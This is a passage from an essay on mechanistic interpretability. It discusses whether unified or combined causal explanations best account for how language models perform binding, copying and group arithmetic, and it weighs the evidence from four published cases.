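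The better account combines several mechanisms, but it is still a unifying explanation. One formula with three terms covers every position in the list, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar patterns in ten tasks. The mechanisms also work together on the same prompt instead of each handling separate cases. The lexical mechanism would fail on its own for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because each word can only attend to earlier words, so the model can't attach "tea" to the earlier word "Tim". For these questions, the model relies more on the reflexive mechanism.

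### Choosing an explanation for each input

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the idea of combining mechanisms from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, who introduced it in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). In that paper, an explanation is a causal model, a small diagram of intermediate steps that researchers can test by intervention. Pîslar and colleagues assign different inputs to different causal models instead of using one model for all inputs. If none of these models describes what happens on an input, they assign it to a model without intermediate steps, which is trivially accurate because it describes nothing inside the network.

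This makes it possible to measure the trade-off between an explanation's strength and its faithfulness. Strength is the number of inputs for which the explanation proposes intermediate steps, and faithfulness is how accurately those steps predict the effects of interventions. Suppose algorithm A meets the required standard of faithfulness on 60 of 100 inputs, and algorithm B meets it on 55, 35 of which A also covers. Together they cover 80. In experiments with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and Boolean logic, combined models were stronger than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

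A combination of algorithms starts with an advantage over a single algorithm, because it can assign each input to whichever member fits it best. A fair comparison would also count the information needed to state which algorithm applies to which input. For 1,000 inputs and two algorithms, an arbitrary list of assignments takes 1,000 bits. A rule such as "A for addition and B for subtraction" takes far fewer, and it also makes predictions about new inputs. The formula for binding is a rule of this kind, because it changes the balance between mechanisms according to position in the list.

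### Four results from a selected sample

Group multiplication and modular addition count as partial successes for unifying accounts, although the account of group multiplication failed for nearly half of the networks in the main experiment. Binding and copying count against the simpler account. For copying, Feucht and colleagues found two groups of heads. If we score this as two wins and two losses, treat the cases as a random sample, and start by treating every success rate as equally likely, there is a 90% probability that unifying accounts succeed between 19% and 81% of the time.

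Even that wide range makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because these cases are not a random sample. Researchers study groups and modular addition because the mathematics is fully known and small networks can learn it, and such tasks may favour compact accounts. Researchers also have more reason to publish a comparison when they have a new explanation. In all four cases, the people who proposed the more successful account also designed the main test of it.

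In both cases where the unifying explanation lost to a rival, the single mechanism worked on a narrow range of inputs and failed when researchers widened it. Position explained binding well in texts with two or three clauses but not in texts with 20, and token induction heads explained the copying of random tokens but not translation. Researchers should therefore test a mechanism on the cases least like those that suggested it before accepting that it covers a whole class.
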